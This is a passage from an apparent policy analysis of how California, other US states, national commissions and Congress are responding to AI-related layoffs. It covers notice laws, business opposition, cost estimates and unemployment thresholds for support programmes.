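The final law changes what a layoff notice must contain but doesn't require employers to give it any earlier. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer must say which jobs it is cutting, which tasks the technology will take over and what kind of technology it is. The state must publish a summary every quarter. This information could still help workers who learn that their employer is automating their whole occupation and decide to train for a different one.

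The law adds no new penalty for employers that leave this information out. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, although its text gives no start date and California laws usually take effect on 1 January.

California's Senate, which had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, approved the final version by 29 votes to 10, so the vote was probably close to a party-line split. In national polls, voters of both parties agree that the government should protect workers from AI, but California's legislators did not agree to a similar extent.

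### Business groups and the say-do gap

By the committee's July hearing on SB 951, 29 organisations had registered outright opposition. They included the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology industry group TechNet, and associations of banks, hospitals, retailers and restaurants. The 28 registered supporters were mostly unions and included no employers' association.

In the Milken poll, at least 82% of business leaders personally supported each of the six policies, including advance notice. Those leaders all worked for very large companies, whereas many of the bill's opponents represent smaller employers, such as landscapers and farmers. But two of the opponents, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, represent some of the largest companies in the world, so company size only partly explains the difference between the poll results and the opposition to the bill.

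A leader could also support notice but dislike this bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that the June version counted contractors as well as employees, and that companies making AI-related layoffs would have duties that companies making equally large cuts for other reasons would not. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, also opposed the bill. It says it supports transparency about AI at work but wants flexible, clearly defined rules.

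These objections are reasonable, and lawmakers acted on several of them. The June version of the bill covered only layoffs caused entirely by AI, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group pointed out that it would be nearly impossible to prove AI was the only cause. The committee agreed and broadened the bill to cover layoffs in which AI was a substantial cause.

Still, the opposition counts against the pollsters' explanation that nobody wants to move first, since a notice law would bind competitors too. If most leaders of large companies wanted such a law, at least one major business association would probably support some version of it. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. It also opposed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on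 automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025. Union leaders then told him that his decisions on a package of eight AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign he ran. He signed the revised version in September 2026, but *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he approved only some of the package.

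Some of California's other new laws protect particular jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that stops the California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, and another that requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. These laws may help the workers they cover more than training would, but they do not prepare anyone for a different job.

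### Other states

Connecticut's governor signed a law in June 2026 requiring employers to state in layoff notices whether AI or other technological change is connected to the cuts. According to Giella, the law took effect in October, so it is too new to show whether employers there will disclose more than those in New York. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that New York's checkbox would remain just a checkbox until the state gave clear guidance on what counts and whether employers have to answer.

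New York's legislature has passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act. Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports that businesses with more than 50 employees would file yearly reports on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Of these state measures, it is the closest to an AI workforce impact assessment, but the reports would mostly describe changes after they had happened. The New York State Senate reported in late August that the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

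New Jersey has a stronger notice rule than California, and it applies whatever the cause of the layoff. Since 2023, employers with at least 100 workers have had to give 90 days' notice of a large layoff and pay each laid-off worker a week's wages for every year of service.

Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. This notice is different from a warning that AI will replace workers. Utah passed a law in 2023 that makes it legally safer for companies to contribute to portable benefits for contractors, but the contributions are voluntary.

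### The two commissions

Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former Speaker of the House, co-chair the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. Two think tanks host it, the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the left-leaning Urban Institute. It is seeking money from foundations, companies and individuals. Its members plan to spend a year writing policy "playbooks" for several possible futures. The commission has not yet made recommendations, so it has not endorsed any of the six policies.

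The other group, a task force, has finished its work. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on US technological competitiveness, set it up with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. SCSP's *AI & the Future of Work* names the co-chairs as Republican Senator Mike Rounds, Democratic Senator Mark Warner and one representative each from NVIDIA and SCSP. The members included an OpenAI representative.

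The final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, makes 19 recommendations for governments and others to act on, ideally within 12 to 24 months. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) describes the measures for workers, and none exactly matches a policy in the poll.

- The task force recommends portable accounts, but they pay for training rather than retirement savings or health cover.
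- It favours short credentials that students can combine, but EconoTimes does not mention free community college.
- It proposes adjustment assistance for workers affected by AI. This could include wage insurance, as the earlier programme for workers affected by trade did.
- EconoTimes lists neither advance notice nor impact assessments, the two policies in the poll that would restrict employers most directly.

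The task force also wants the Labor Department to lead a data partnership with companies, states and colleges. That seems less demanding of companies than the Clarity Act, which would require them to report. Several other recommendations, such as subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, would increase AI use and probably raise demand for NVIDIA's chips. They may still be good ideas, but NVIDIA has a financial interest in them.

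The two groups are weaker evidence of a wide consensus than they first appear, because some of the same people are involved in both the groups and the bills. Raimondo co-chairs the commission, served on the task force and endorsed Kelly's bill, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Warner co-chaired the task force and is a lead sponsor of the Clarity Act.

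### Why Congress has been slow

In recent Congresses, about 2% of bills on all subjects have become law in their own right. If each of the eight bills in the table had a 2% chance, the chance of at least one becoming law would be about 15%. The lack of a new law is therefore weak evidence that Congress is especially reluctant to act on AI and jobs.

Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of reporting rules. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimates that an earlier, broader version of the bill would have cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year. California has about 18 million workers, so the set-up cost is about ten cents per worker.

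Helping displaced workers costs far more. The federal programme for workers affected by trade spent about $27,000 per person. At that rate, it would cost $3.8 billion to help everyone whose job cut was attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, and $27 billion to help a million people.

The Milken poll did not cover who should pay for spending on that scale. Kelly would charge the AI industry, and Trump voters were less keen than Kamala Harris voters to make technology companies pay for lost jobs. The SCSP task force proposes an "AI Prosperity Fund" but leaves its size and financing open. According to EconoTimes, the money could come from existing workforce programmes, the AI sector or other government revenue. People from both parties can endorse such a fund more easily than a particular tax, so disagreement over who should pay probably holds up large programmes more than disagreement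 over whether workers deserve help.

Uncertainty about job losses is another reason for caution. At a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said the early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI, and that hiring of young workers in exposed fields may have begun to slow before the main generative AI models came out. This uncertainty is a good reason to hesitate over an expensive programme, but not to delay the data bills, which are meant to reduce it.

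Those bills would not remove it entirely, because employers' explanations for layoffs can be unreliable. The California Assembly committee cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

Voters may also care about the issue without putting much pressure on politicians. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority, but people can say that and still vote mainly on prices or immigration. California's unions made a more direct threat by tying their support for a presidential candidate to particular bills, but still got only part of what they wanted.

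Opposition to regulation most affects rules on employers. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) contrasts the senators' concern about jobs with the Trump administration's promotion of AI as key to US competitiveness. Republicans who want to impose new duties on companies therefore risk a dispute with Trump. In California, where Democrats control the government, SB 951 passed despite business opposition, but by then it had lost the provisions that would have cost employers the most.

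### Waiting or acting early

In May 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to review the notice law, training programmes and support for displaced workers. The California Chamber of Commerce said lawmakers should not impose new rules until the review was complete. The argument for waiting also applies to training, because governments that pay to retrain people now may prepare them for jobs that AI will take over next. GovAI warns that overreacting could waste resources, but also that preparing too little could leave workers without support.

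Waiting to legislate is harmful because laws take time to have any effect. California's study of AI and hiring is due in January 2028. If it recommends that employers give notice when AI leads them to stop hiring, a law passed that year would normally take effect in January 2029. By then, a graduate who began looking for work in mid-2026 would have been in the job market for two and a half years.

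*AI and the Workforce* and *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Equitable Growth, both argue that uncertainty is no reason to do nothing. Their case is strongest for policies that help people however they lost their jobs. For example, a notice rule like New Jersey's helps a worker whose employer loses a big contract, even if AI never causes mass unemployment.

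For expensive programmes, the SCSP task force recommends that Congress set thresholds in advance, such as a certain rise in unemployment, and that support begin or expand when the economy reaches them. Lawmakers could then settle the details before a crisis without paying for help that nobody needs yet. Wyden's bill works similarly.

Choosing a threshold is difficult, however. Unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, and about 7 million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach Wyden's 8.5%. If AI eliminated two million office jobs and none of those workers found another, the rate would rise only to about 5.5%, and the workers would not qualify for the full 52 weeks. Such losses would reach thresholds for particular occupations or regions sooner, but those thresholds require much better data than the government has. Collecting better data is therefore the most urgent step. It is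 cheap, and researchers will need figures from before any large disruption to measure what AI has changed.
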